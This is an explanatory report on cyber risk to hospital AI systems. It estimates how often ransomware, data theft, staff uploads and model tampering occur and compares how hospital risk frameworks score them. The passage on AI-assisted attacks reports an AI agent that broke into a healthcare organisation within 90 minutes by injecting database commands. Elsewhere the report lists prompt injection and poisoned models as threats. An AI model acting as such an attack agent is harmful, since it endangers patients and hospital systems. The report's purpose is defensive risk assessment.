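| Median time from arrival to CT scan for stroke | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

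The departments were much busier but scanned stroke patients just as quickly. The study compares one period with another and has no control group, so something other than the attack may explain part of the change. Visits were still well above their original level after the attacked hospitals had recovered, which suggests the attack didn't cause the whole increase.

Evidence on deaths at hospitals near an attacked one is mixed. McGlave and colleagues found no increase across the country. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review, cites a fall from 40% to 4.5% at such hospitals in the share of people who survived with good brain function after their hearts stopped outside hospital. Such figures usually come from very few patients (one survivor out of 22 would be 4.5%), so the true effect could be far smaller. The national result is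 more reliable for patients in general, but serious harm to a small group who need treatment within minutes might not show up in it.

### What does losing the AI add?

Most of the harm in these studies probably had little to do with AI. The data in the largest one ends in 2021, before hospitals began using note-drafting tools widely. Losing access to a patient's scans or allergy records is also a bigger problem for doctors than losing an AI's advice, and losing an AI tool matters only if it was helping. But AI could make future attacks more harmful if hospitals come to depend on it.

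Staff who rely on AI may lose practice at doing the work themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres might explain the drop. It also didn't involve a cyberattack, but an outage would likewise leave doctors working without a tool they had become used to. A nurse who had always worked with a sepsis alert might also be slower to recognise sepsis without it.

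A hospital may also have fewer people to fall back on. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and AI could replace one of them. Suppose that a programme screens 100 women a day and has kept only enough radiologists for 100 readings. If the AI fails for ten working days and the programme still wants two readings for each woman, the shortage is:

(200 − 100) × 10 = 1,000 readings.

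The programme could accept one reading, which would probably miss more cancers, or it could make women wait longer for their results. A short delay in routine screening is unlikely to hurt many people. Losing AI that picks out urgent brain scans would be worse if the hospital had cut its night staff, assuming the AI would always be available.

AI also gives the hospital more to repair. Hospitals often have several AI tools, many with their own servers, suppliers or data connections. Staff would normally restore the health record and the PACS first, since the AI can't work without them. A sepsis alert could therefore stay off for days after the hospital announced that its main systems were back.

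## How likely is each kind of attack?

The evidence on likelihood is good for ransomware, patchy for data theft and very poor for tampering. An attack serious enough to disrupt care hits roughly 1% of American hospitals in an average year. At most large hospitals, someone probably puts patient data into an unapproved AI tool at least once a year. Nobody knows how often attackers alter the output of clinical AI, because the main counts don't measure it.

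### Counts of attacks on health care

The most useful counts come from the United States, and each measures something different. The health department's Office for Civil Rights publicly tracks breaches of patient data. The FBI (2026) counts complaints from victims of internet crime. The Health Management Academy, a membership organisation for leaders of health systems, collects news reports and hospital statements about attacks that disrupted care. Van Alstin's *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* reports the academy's latest results, which run to September 2026.

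| Source | Latest count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Office for Civil Rights | 776 breaches in 2025 | Attacks that expose no patient data; breaches affecting fewer than 500 people |
| FBI | 460 ransomware and 182 data breach complaints from health care in 2025 | Victims who tell nobody, or tell only a local FBI office |
| Health Management Academy | 65 disruptions to care since January 2022 | Disruptions that never became public; attacks on suppliers |

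The same attack can appear in all three, so adding them together would count some attacks more than once. The Academy also found that up to one in five attacks on hospitals and other care providers never appear on the government's tracker.

Hacking caused about 81% of the breaches in the tracker between 2022 and 2025. The rest include lost laptops and records sent to the wrong person.

The number of breaches is more useful for estimating likelihood than the number of patients affected. Health organisations reported 592 hacks in 2024, affecting 259 million Americans, according to the AHA (2025), but the attack on Change Healthcare alone affected 190 million of them.

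Health care made 642 complaints to the FBI, the most of any sector, compared with 447 from financial services (AHA, 2026). These figures aren't adjusted for the number of organisations in each sector, so they don't prove that a hospital is more likely to be attacked than a bank.

The counts also disagree about the trend. Health care made fewer than 258 ransomware complaints in 2024 and 460 in 2025, a rise of more than 78%. The Academy's count of disruptions to care shows no such rise:

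| Year | Attacks that disrupted care |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 |
| 2023 | 21 |
| 2024 | 13 |
| 2025 | 12 |
| 2026, to the end of September | 8 |

More victims may have reported attacks to the FBI, or many of the new victims may have been small clinics whose attacks never made the news. Hospitals may also have become better at containing attacks.

Some much larger numbers don't help estimate how likely an attack is. *UK Healthcare Sector Records Tenfold Increase in Cyber-Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company SonicWall recorded 264,000 "events" in British health care in the first five months of 2026. SonicWall sells firewalls, which typically log every suspicious connection, so one automated scan can produce many events without anyone getting in.

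### A base rate for disruptive attacks

A base rate is how often something happens across a whole group. Here it is the number of attacks per year divided by the number of hospitals at risk. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, and the Academy's data covers 4.75 years:

65 ÷ 4.75 = 13.7 attacks a year

13.7 ÷ 6,000 = about 0.2% a year.

This is too low, because one attack can hit many hospitals. Of the 65 attacks, 21 hit at least two hospitals. The largest, on a national hospital system in May 2024, took health records offline at about 140. Even if the other 20 hit only two hospitals each, the total would be:

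44 + (20 × 2) + 140 = 224 hospitals

224 ÷ 4.75 ÷ 6,000 = about 0.8% a year.

More than half of that total comes from one attack, and without it the rate falls to 0.3%. McGlave and colleagues counted 163 attacked hospitals between 2016 and 2021, or about 0.5% a year.

The FBI's count gives a rough ceiling. If each of the 460 ransomware complaints in 2025 had come from a different hospital, the rate would be:

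460 ÷ 6,000 = about 8% a year.

The true rate is probably much lower, since the health sector also includes clinics, insurers and many other organisations. However, some hospitals never report an attack. A range of 1% to 8% is therefore reasonable, and the true rate is more likely to be near the bottom.

These are averages for all hospitals. Attacked hospitals tend to be busier and less rural than others, so the 400-bed example hospital should assume its risk is somewhat above average. An annual chance of 1% to 8% becomes a 3% to 22% chance over three years. The hospital gave ransomware a likelihood of 3, "possible within a few years", which could describe either 3% or 22%.

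### Data theft and staff uploads

Dividing the 776 breaches by 6,000 hospitals in the same way would be wrong, because the tracker also covers doctors' practices, insurers and suppliers. Suppliers were involved in 43% of the breaches in the first half of 2026, according to *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (Rosanes, 2026). But the tracker has no category for AI products, so it can't provide a rate for AI suppliers.

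A hospital's risk rises with the number of companies that hold its data. Suppose that each supplier has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, independently of the others. A hospital with one cloud AI supplier then has a 1% chance of being affected. With 30 suppliers, the chance that at least one has a breach is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ = about 26%.

Uploads to unapproved AI tools are much more common, but most affect too few patients to appear in the public tracker. For instance, the two at psychiatric facilities in Washington State fell far below its 500-patient threshold.

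Surveys give a better idea of how often this happens. In the one described earlier, 20% of hospital staff admitted using unapproved AI. If the example hospital has 2,000 employees, that would be 400 people. Suppose that each has a 1% chance of entering identifiable patient data during the year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ = about 98%.

If the chance per person were only 0.2%, the chance of at least one upload would still be 55%. The 1% and 0.2% are guesses, but with so many users, the hospital should expect an upload under almost any plausible assumption.

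### Why tampering is hard to count

An attacker who altered one patient's X-ray would affect too few people to appear in the public tracker. The attack also wouldn't lead to a ransomware complaint or close an emergency department. All three counts could therefore stay the same even if tampering became common.

To confirm a malicious case, investigators have to show that the AI's output was wrong and that someone had deliberately changed the system or its data. Suppose someone tampers with the example hospital's mammography reader and it misses a tumour. Staff would probably attribute the miss to ordinary error, and the cancer might go undetected until the woman's next screening, a year or more later. By then the hospital may have deleted the network logs, and the supplier may have replaced the model.

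Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, and regulators learn about faulty medical devices mainly from manufacturers and hospitals. If staff mistake tampering for an ordinary error, these records will list it as one or omit it.

A calculation shows how little a lack of reports would prove. If the 81% of surveyed hospitals that use AI is typical, about 4,900 American hospitals have some. Suppose that a whole year passed without a confirmed case at any of them. A statistical rule of thumb says that when an event doesn't occur in a large group, its true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3 divided by the size of the group. If hospitals detected and reported every case, the limit would be:

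3 ÷ 4,900 = about 0.06% a year.

If they recognised and reported only 1 case in 100, the limit would be 100 times higher:

3 ÷ (4,900 × 0.01) = about 6% a year.

So the same year without reports could mean at most 3 attacks across the country, or as many as 300.

The best reason to think tampering is rare is that, like poisoning, it offers most criminals no easy way to make money. But someone might still tamper with a system to hurt a particular patient, or a gang might threaten to alter records unless the hospital pays.

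### How attackers' use of AI changes the rate

Attackers now use AI, which makes past attack rates a less reliable guide to the future. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used software designed for testing an organisation's defences. Its AI agents look for weaknesses in everything the target has connected to the internet and quickly try to exploit them. The results ranged from outages to intruders gaining control of systems, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

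Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the weaknesses were all known and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. But attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent, which can increase the number of victims even if each attempt is less likely to succeed. For example, a gang working by hand might attack 20 hospitals a year and get into 2 of them (10%). If AI agents let it attack 400 a year, it would have 8 victims even if it got into only 2% of them.

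Faster attacks also give hospitals less time to fix a known flaw. Johnson relays an account by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, with hardly any other instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it inject commands into a database.

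The increase seems to be very recent. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had not yet seen more exploitation of software flaws when the head of the NCSC warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Three weeks later, the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen, although the news accounts give no figures.

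The FBI followed with a similar warning on 5 December. It said that attackers had used AI against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI says the attack software Artex shows a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The NCSC identified Artex as the attack software getting the most attention.

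Neither warning singles out hospitals in these accounts. The NCSC referred to "multiple sectors", and the FBI named only government and law enforcement. The United States classes health care as critical infrastructure, so the FBI's warning may cover hospitals too. In Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*, John Riggi of the American Hospital Association argues that AI is making attacks on health care worse. But he represents hospitals and gives no figure for AI's share of the attacks.

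Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items* cites IBM's annual study of data breaches, which found that AI-driven attacks rose 56% from the previous year's study. Every organisation in IBM's study had suffered a breach, so the figure can't show whether breaches have become more common. Attackers might have used AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand.

The counts used for the base rate end before October 2026, so they barely reflect this change. Attacks disrupted both the University of New Mexico's hospitals and University Hospitals in Cleveland that month. Two attacks in a month don't by themselves indicate a surge, because at the Academy's average of 1.14 attacks a month, about a third of months would have two or more by chance.

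Until newer counts appear, a cautious hospital might double its estimate for disruptive attacks, say from 1% to 2% a year. Doubling is a judgement, but it stays well within the range of 1% to 8%. The hospital could also double its estimate for data theft, since criminals often get in through the kinds of known flaws that AI agents look for. Its estimate for staff uploads can stay the same, because they need no attacker. The effect on tampering is less clear. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals, so most would presumably still want money or information.

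### What does a breach cost?

The cost of a breach belongs to the impact half of a score, but hospitals often quote it alongside the number of breaches. The figure they usually quote comes from the same IBM study, which put the average cost of a health care breach at $6.64 million in 2026. Health care had the most expensive breaches of any industry for the 13th year in a row, according to Diaz (2026), in *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*.

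IBM based its 2026 estimates on 602 organisations in many industries that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Earlier editions relied on interviews with staff at the affected organisations. The estimates in those editions included the costs of detecting the breach, notifying people, dealing with the aftermath and losing business, but not harm to patients. The main average also excluded very large breaches.

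The $6.64 million is an international average, and an American hospital might pay more. Across all industries, the average was $11.5 million in the United States and almost $5 million worldwide.

The FBI's figures for losses from ransomware are far lower. More than 3,600 victims across all sectors reported just over $32 million in 2025:

$32,000,000 ÷ 3,600 = about $9,000 each.

This figure normally excludes lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and the cost of hiring specialists to repair the systems, and some victims gave no amount. A hospital that used the figure to rate impact would badly underestimate the cost of an attack.

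### Estimates for each threat

The ranges below are rough annual chances for a hospital like the one in the example. Only the range for disruptive attacks comes directly from counts. The figures for suppliers are guesses around the 1% used above. The ranges for tampering and extraction are wide because hospitals could miss nearly every case, but the low end is more plausible for both because most criminals would gain little from them.

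| Threat | Evidence of frequency | Quality of evidence | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff put patient data into an unapproved AI tool | Staff surveys and a few disclosed cases | Fair for use of the tools, poor for patient data | 50% to 98% |
| Ransomware or another attack disrupts the hospital | 65 attacks since 2022; 460 FBI complaints in 2025 | Good | 1% to 8% |
| Thieves steal data from an AI supplier | Three breaches described earlier; suppliers involved in 43% of health breaches | Fair for breaches, poor for the number of suppliers at risk | 0.5% to 5% for each supplier |
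| An attack on a supplier stops its AI | A few large attacks on other kinds of supplier | Poor | 0.5% to 5% for each supplier |
| Someone alters the AI's inputs or output, including by prompt injection | Mostly experiments | Very poor | Under 0.1% to several percent |
| The hospital receives a poisoned or altered model | Experiments and invented scenarios | Very poor | Under 0.1% to several percent |
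| Someone extracts patient data from a model | Experiments | Very poor | Under 0.1% to several percent |

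## How do hospital risk frameworks score a cyber threat?

Hospitals mostly score cyber threats with the same general methods they use for falls, floods and budget cuts, though some organizations publish separate ratings for AI systems. Four common methods are the risk matrix, failure mode analysis, hazard vulnerability analysis and FAIR, which gives results in money. They can produce very different results for the same threat because they measure different things.

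Two threats to the example hospital show the differences:

- **Ransomware.** Criminals lock the health record, the PACS and the mammography reader's server. Staff know within minutes.
- **Hidden tampering.** Someone alters the mammography reader's model so that it gives low scores to some cancers. Staff put the misses down to ordinary error, and nobody finds the change for a year.

All the ratings below are illustrative, and another hospital could reasonably choose different ones.

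### The eight risk domains

Before rating a threat, a hospital has to work out what kinds of harm it could do. The American Society for Healthcare Risk Management (ASHRM), a professional association, divides hospital risks into eight domains. At the example hospital, an attack could cause harm in all of them:

| Domain | Possible harm from an attack |
|---|---|
| Operational | Breast screening falls behind while the reader is down |
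| Patient safety | A radiologist misses a cancer |
| Strategic | The hospital depends on a supplier it no longer trusts |
| Financial | The hospital loses income and pays for repairs |
| Human capital | Overworked radiologists resign |
| Legal and regulatory | Patients sue |
| Technology | Staff have to rebuild the servers |
| Hazard | The emergency department closes, as it might after a flood |

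A Swedish hospital, Capio S:t Göran, used these domains when it prepared to replace one of its two breast screening radiologists with AI. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* (Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff and outside experts suggested 87 risks, which the researchers reduced to 23 by removing overlaps. The 23 risks covered every domain except hazard.

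Gerigoorian and colleagues put cybersecurity in the technology domain, the supplier's handling of private data in the strategic domain, and shutdowns of the AI in the operational domain. One attack on an AI supplier could therefore appear as three risks with three different owners. They partly dealt with this by giving some risks a second domain.

### The risk matrix

The risk matrix is the simplest of the four methods. It multiplies likelihood by impact, as the example hospital's register does, to give a score out of 25.

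A widely copied British version comes from the National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), a former NHS body. NPSA's *Model matrix* describes each impact rating in eight categories, including complaints, staffing and bad publicity. These three matter most for a cyberattack:

| Impact | Harm to people | Money lost | Service interrupted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minimal injury | A small loss | Over 1 hour |
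| 2 Minor | 1 to 3 extra days in hospital | 0.1–0.25% of the budget | Over 8 hours |
| 3 Moderate | 4 to 15 extra days in hospital | 0.25–0.5% of the budget | Over 1 day |
| 4 Major | Long-term disability | 0.5–1% of the budget | Over 1 week |
| 5 Catastrophic | Death | Over 1% of the budget | Permanently |

The likelihood ratings run from 1 ("will probably never happen") to 5 ("will undoubtedly happen"). The NPSA recommends basing them on an estimated frequency wherever possible. United Lincolnshire Hospitals NHS Trust's *Risk Scoring Guide* (2018) rates a chance of 0.1–1% as 2, 1–10% as 3, 10–50% as 4, and anything higher as 5.

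Percentages let a hospital check its ratings against data. American counts suggest that a disruptive attack has a 1% to 8% chance of hitting the example hospital in a year. If the trust's percentages are annual, that is a likelihood of 3, which matches the hospital's risk register. But the register takes account of existing protections. The inherent scores, which ignore them, are:

ransomware: likelihood 4 × impact 5 = 20

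hidden tampering: likelihood 1 × impact 5 = 5

Both threats get the highest impact rating, 5, because either could kill a patient. The likelihood rating of 1 for tampering is much less certain than the 4 for ransomware. Plausible estimates for tampering range from under 0.1% to several percent a year, which would give a likelihood rating from 1 to 3. Tampering could therefore score 5, 10 or 15, which the NPSA grades as moderate, high and extreme.

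The choice of impact category also changes the score. If ransomware stops a service for three days, the interruption rates only 3, for a score of 4 × 3 = 12. A hospital that saw ransomware as an IT problem might score only the interruption. Scoring the harm to patients, as Riggi advises hospitals to do first, gives 20.

The NPSA's likelihood rating measures the chance of the harm, not of the attack, so a hospital shouldn't combine the chance of any attack with the worst result it can imagine. For ransomware, the chance of harm is fairly close to the chance of an attack, because an attack on the example hospital would lead to an expected 1.5 extra deaths among Medicare patients alone. The difference is much larger for a stolen staff password, which criminals may never use to harm anyone.

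Risk matrices can give the same score different labels. The NPSA's matrix labels a 5 "moderate" and a 15 "extreme", while Lincolnshire's labels them "low" and "high". After hospitals merge, a board that sees only the labels could misjudge a risk.

Some matrices don't multiply the ratings. A clinical safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers the sharing of patient records, uses a 5 × 5 grid that gives each square a rating from 1 to 5. A catastrophic event gets a 5 if its likelihood is high and a 3 if its likelihood is very low. Hidden tampering would therefore fall in the middle of the scale rather than near the bottom.

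Riggi also gives a longer formula for ranking cyber risks:

(threat + vulnerability + impact) × (probability + velocity) = risk.

Velocity is how quickly the threat is approaching. Malware that criminals are using now would score higher than the end of support for an old version of Windows, which hospitals know about months ahead. Riggi points out that a threat creates no risk without a vulnerability. But the formula adds the two, so a threat gets a score even when the vulnerability is zero. Multiplying them would avoid this.

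### Failure mode analysis

Failure mode analysis comes from engineering. A team lists how each step of a process could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. Di Palma and colleagues recommend a version of it for hospital AI, arguing that some errors are inevitable and it is better to look for them in advance.

For the mammography reader, the list might begin like this:

1. The X-ray machine sends an image to the PACS, but an intruder alters it on the way.
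2. The PACS sends a copy to the reader, but the connection fails and the copy never arrives.
3. The reader scores the image with a model that someone has altered.
4. The score goes back to the PACS but ends up with the wrong patient.

Two of these failures require an attacker, and the other two could be accidents. Listing them together is useful because staff may not be able to tell an attack from an accident, and one check may catch both.

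The team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 in three ways and multiplies the ratings:

severity × occurrence × detectability = risk priority number.

Detectability runs in the opposite direction from what its name suggests. A 1 means that staff would almost certainly notice the failure in time, and a 10 means that they almost certainly wouldn't. The two threats get these scores:

| Threat | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
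|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 |
| Hidden tampering | 9 | 1 | 9 | 81 |

Ransomware scored four times as high as tampering on the matrix, but it scores only 11% higher when detectability is counted. Its occurrence rating is five times that of tampering, but tampering's detectability rating is 4.5 times that of ransomware, so the two differences almost cancel out.

There is a good reason to count detectability, because a fault that nobody notices keeps harming people. Suppose that 12,000 women a year have a mammogram at the hospital, that 6 in 1,000 of them have cancer, and that the altered model causes radiologists to miss one cancer in ten. Over a year, the number of missed cancers would be:

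12,000 × 0.006 × 0.1 = about 7.

If staff found the problem after a week, the expected number would be about 0.14. A weekly check that lowered the detectability rating from 9 to 4 would cut the score from 81 to 36, even though it would not stop the attack.

The result depends heavily on how the team defines its scales. Ransomware had a likelihood of 4 out of 5 on the matrix but gets 5 out of 10 for occurrence, because the hospital reserves the top of its ten-point scale for failures that happen every week. If the team had doubled the matrix likelihood ratings instead, ransomware would score 9 × 8 × 2 = 144 and tampering 9 × 2 × 9 = 162, which reverses their order.

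A version of failure mode analysis from the US Department of Veterans Affairs multiplies severity by probability, each scored from 1 to 4, and covers detectability in a separate yes-or-no question instead of multiplying by it. Failure mode analysis doesn't suit ransomware well, because it examines one process at a time and ransomware can stop dozens at once.

### Hazard vulnerability analysis

Emergency planners use hazard vulnerability analysis to decide which disasters to prepare for. The best-known tool is a spreadsheet from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. It comes with 61 hazards already listed, but it has no manual and its instructions are incomplete, according to ASPR TRACIE (2024), an information service of the US health department.

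A group of staff rates the probability of each hazard and six aspects of its severity, usually from 1 to 3. The long-standing version of Kaiser's formula turns these ratings into a percentage:

risk = (probability ÷ 3) × (total of the six severity ratings ÷ 18).

CentraCare's *Hazard & Vulnerability Analysis Template* has the same seven columns. The last three ratings are reversed, so preparedness scores range from 1 for a well-prepared hospital to 3 for a badly prepared one. The Hospital Association of Southern California's archived *Hazard and Vulnerability Assessment Tool* expresses the same idea with the formula "severity = (magnitude - mitigation)".

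The example hospital's ratings might be:

| | Ransomware | Hidden tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3 | 1 |
| Human impact | 3 | 3 |
| Property impact | 1 | 1 |
| Business impact | 3 | 2 |
| Preparedness | 2 | 3 |
| Internal response | 2 | 3 |
| External response | 2 | 3 |

ransomware: (3 ÷ 3) × (13 ÷ 18) = 72%

hidden tampering: (1 ÷ 3) × (15 ÷ 18) = 28%

Each percentage is a share of the maximum score, so ransomware's 72% is not its chance of hitting the hospital. Tampering has a higher severity total than ransomware because the hospital has rehearsed a ransomware attack but has no plan for finding an altered model.

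The 2021 version of Kaiser's tool also uses the hospital's record of real emergencies. ASPR TRACIE's *Kaiser Permanente Hazard Vulnerability Analysis* describes this as a way to inform the analysis more fully. These records should improve the estimates for storms and power cuts, and perhaps for ransomware, but they can't do much for hidden tampering because it never led the hospital to declare an emergency.

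Another version, from Children's Hospital Colorado, has separate ratings for the chance that an event happens and the chance that the hospital has to respond. This distinction is useful for AI. If the note-drafting tool fails for an afternoon, doctors can type their own notes, and the emergency team doesn't have to respond.

The US health department has its own online tool, the Risk Identification and Site Criticality (RISC) Toolkit 2.0, which covers 67 hazards. It multiplies three scores:

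threat × vulnerability × consequence = risk.

In February 2026, ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office, added cybersecurity questions to the toolkit (*New RISC 2.0 Cyber Module Will Help Strengthen Health Care Facilities’ Cybersecurity*, 2026). The answers show how closely a hospital's policies and protections match two sets of official recommendations, according to ASPR's *Cybersecurity Module*. Hospitals that already use the toolkit can add the results to their assessments of other hazards, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A good result means that the hospital is well protected, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm one would do.

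### FAIR

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) estimates how much money an organisation could lose:

frequency of losses × size of each loss = expected loss per year.

Analysts can split the frequency further into the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. If the example hospital faced 40 serious attempts a year and 0.05% of them succeeded, the frequency would be 40 × 0.0005 = 2% a year.

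The hospital estimates each input as a range. For ransomware, it uses a probability of 1% to 8% a year, with a central estimate of 2%. These figures come from hospitals that already had some protections, so they describe current risk rather than inherent risk. The central loss estimate of $12 million is close to the average cost of an American data breach. The figures for tampering are little more than guesses about lawsuits and the cost of rechecking a year's mammograms.

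| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1% × $5 million = $50,000 | 2% × $12 million = $240,000 | 8% × $60 million = $4.8 million |
| Hidden tampering | 0.05% × $1 million = $500 | 0.1% × $5 million = $5,000 | 3% × $20 million = $600,000 |

The central estimate for ransomware is 48 times the central estimate for tampering, but the high estimate for tampering is more than double the central estimate for ransomware. The matrix's single score of 5 did not show this uncertainty.

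Multiplying the two lowest or the two highest figures exaggerates the range, because both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation instead:

1. A computer picks a frequency and a loss at random from their ranges, with values near the centre more likely.
2. It uses the frequency to decide whether an attack succeeds in an imaginary year, and records the loss if one does.
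3. It repeats this for thousands of imaginary years.
4. It counts how many of those years had losses above $1 million, $5 million and so on.

The result is a graph called a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year. For example, an invented organisation in the guide by Quinn and colleagues has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more. The curve is often more useful than an average. At the central estimates, the example hospital loses an average of $240,000 a year to ransomware, but it loses nothing in 98 years out of 100 and about $12 million in each of the other two.

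Riggi reports that in 2020 the US health department favoured putting numbers on cyber risk because the results are more transparent and easier to repeat. Quinn and colleagues also prefer numbers where the data allow. Stating the risk in money makes it easier to compare the cost of an attack with the cost of preventing it, or to decide how much insurance to buy.

The main weakness of FAIR for a hospital is that it usually counts losses to the organisation. A patient's death then enters the calculation through lawsuits, fines and lost business, which may be small or take years to arrive. A hospital could run a similar calculation for deaths. With a 2% annual chance of ransomware and 1.5 extra deaths among Medicare patients in each attack, it would expect:

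0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 deaths a year, or about one every 33 years.

### How the results compare

Ransomware ranks first under all four methods, but by very different margins:

| Method | Ransomware | Hidden tampering | Ransomware score ÷ tampering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | 20 out of 25 | 5 out of 25 | 4 |
| Failure mode analysis | 90 out of 1,000 | 81 out of 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Hazard vulnerability analysis | 72% | 28% | 2.6 |
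| FAIR, central estimates | $240,000 a year | $5,000 a year | 48 |

Only the FAIR figures are amounts, so only they give meaningful ratios. A matrix score of 20 doesn't mean four times the danger of a 5, and critics question whether anyone should multiply such ratings at all. The ratios in the table show only how far apart the two threats would appear to someone reading the scores.

That appearance can affect spending. A manager with only the matrix might put the whole security budget into backups, while one who had seen the failure mode analysis would probably keep some of the money for checking the mammography reader. The radiology department could reasonably use failure mode analysis to find weak points in its own AI while the finance department uses FAIR to choose insurance, but combining their results in one register is a problem.

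### Why isn't a CVSS score a risk score?

Technical staff often start with yet another number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. One of the flaws in MONAI, the free toolkit for medical imaging AI, scored 8.8. On a 25-point scale, that would be equivalent to:

8.8 × 2.5 = 22.

This would put a single flaw above ransomware, which scored 20. But the conversion is meaningless because CVSS does not measure risk. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, states in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the basic score "Measures Severity, not Risk". NIST, which runs the US government's database of software flaws, gives the same warning in *Vulnerability Metrics*.

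FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* gives each flaw a basic score for the flaw itself, based on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much control it would give them. This score is the same for every organisation. A hospital can refine it with two other groups of measures, one covering how the threat changes over time and the other covering the hospital's own systems. If nobody fills these in, the calculation uses the worst case for both.

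The example hospital might find the same MONAI flaw on three computers:

| Computer | CVSS score | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's laptop with no patient data | 8.8 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Mammography reader's server | 8.8 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Research server with thousands of patients' scans | 8.8 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

The likelihood is higher on the two research computers because researchers often download models from the internet, while the reader loads only files from its supplier.

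Even a refined CVSS score doesn't give the chance of an attack in the next year or its cost to the hospital. CVSS also covers only software flaws, so it doesn't score an employee pasting a patient's record into a chatbot, which is one of the most likely threats in the hospital. CVSS is still useful for deciding which flaws to fix first.

### From a technical finding to the board

Quinn and colleagues' guide, which NIST numbers IR 8286, explains how a finding like the MONAI flaw can reach the people who run an organisation. Each level keeps a risk register and passes its most important entries to the level above. At the example hospital, the process might go like this:

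1. **Finding.** A security scan shows that the mammography reader's server has the flaw.
2. **Scenario.** Security staff add a threat and a consequence, because a flaw does no harm until something exploits it. The entry becomes: "An intruder loads a tampered model file, the reader misses cancers, and patients start treatment late."
3. **Score.** They rate its likelihood and impact, and record the product, which the guide calls exposure. The entry gets 1 × 5 = 5.
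4. **Combination.** The hospital's risk officer groups it with similar entries from other departments, such as a possible attack on the sepsis model.
5. **Common scale.** The officer converts all the scores to the same scale and period.
6. **Enterprise register.** The combined entry joins the hospital's financial, legal and clinical risks, with separate ratings for its effect on money, reputation and the hospital's mission.
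7. **Risk profile.** Senior managers choose the most important entries for a short list, which goes to the board.

The common scale matters because a "high" risk in one department may be only "moderate" in another. A one-year score also can't be compared with a five-year score without an adjustment. Some registers don't use the 1 to 5 ratings. In the guide's sample register, a ransomware attack has a likelihood of 0.9 and an impact of 0.9, for an exposure of about 80%, while the theft of a computer from reception scores 7.5%.

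Combining entries can reveal risks that no single department would see. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a website and a telephone help desk failing at the same time, which may need its own entry. The example hospital could add an entry for an attack that stops the sepsis alert on a day when the wards are short of nurses. Adding the separate scores wouldn't show how much worse that day would be.

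Risk reports also lose detail before they reach the board, which sees a line or two without the CVSS score or the argument about whether the likelihood was 1 or 3. Quinn and colleagues suggest keeping a detailed record for each entry, including the assumptions and the names of those who made the decisions. NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025) is a companion guide to the later steps.

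Ransomware scores well above 10, the level at which the example hospital's board receives regular reports. Hidden tampering scores 5 and stays in the lower registers, although failure mode analysis rated the two almost equally. NIST's guide allows senior risk officers to apply their own judgement to the scores they receive. The risk officer could therefore raise the likelihood of tampering from 1 to 2, on the grounds that nobody has good data. Tampering would then score 10, and the board would receive regular reports on it.

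## How do health-sector guidance and regulators rate AI systems?

The most detailed American scheme for rating hospital AI comes from the Health Sector Coordinating Council. It gives each system a total score out of 15 and uses that score to assign one of four risk tiers. Regulators take other approaches. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks how easily someone could exploit a weakness in a device, American privacy law requires hospitals to analyse the risks to their data, and the European Union sets risk classes by law. None of them gives a hospital a number it can copy directly into its risk register.

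### The Council's scoring scheme

The Council published two guides in 2026. The first, from April, covers AI that hospitals buy from suppliers. The second, *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), covers how a hospital should oversee all its AI. It is dated May but came out on 1 June. In its announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), the Council advises hospitals to use the two together.

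Both guides score a system from 0 to 3 on the same five dimensions. Only the May guide defines each score:

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety impact | None | Indirect | Moderate | High and direct |
| Influence on clinical decisions | None | Gives information | Shapes decisions | Drives decisions |
| Autonomy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 or 5 |
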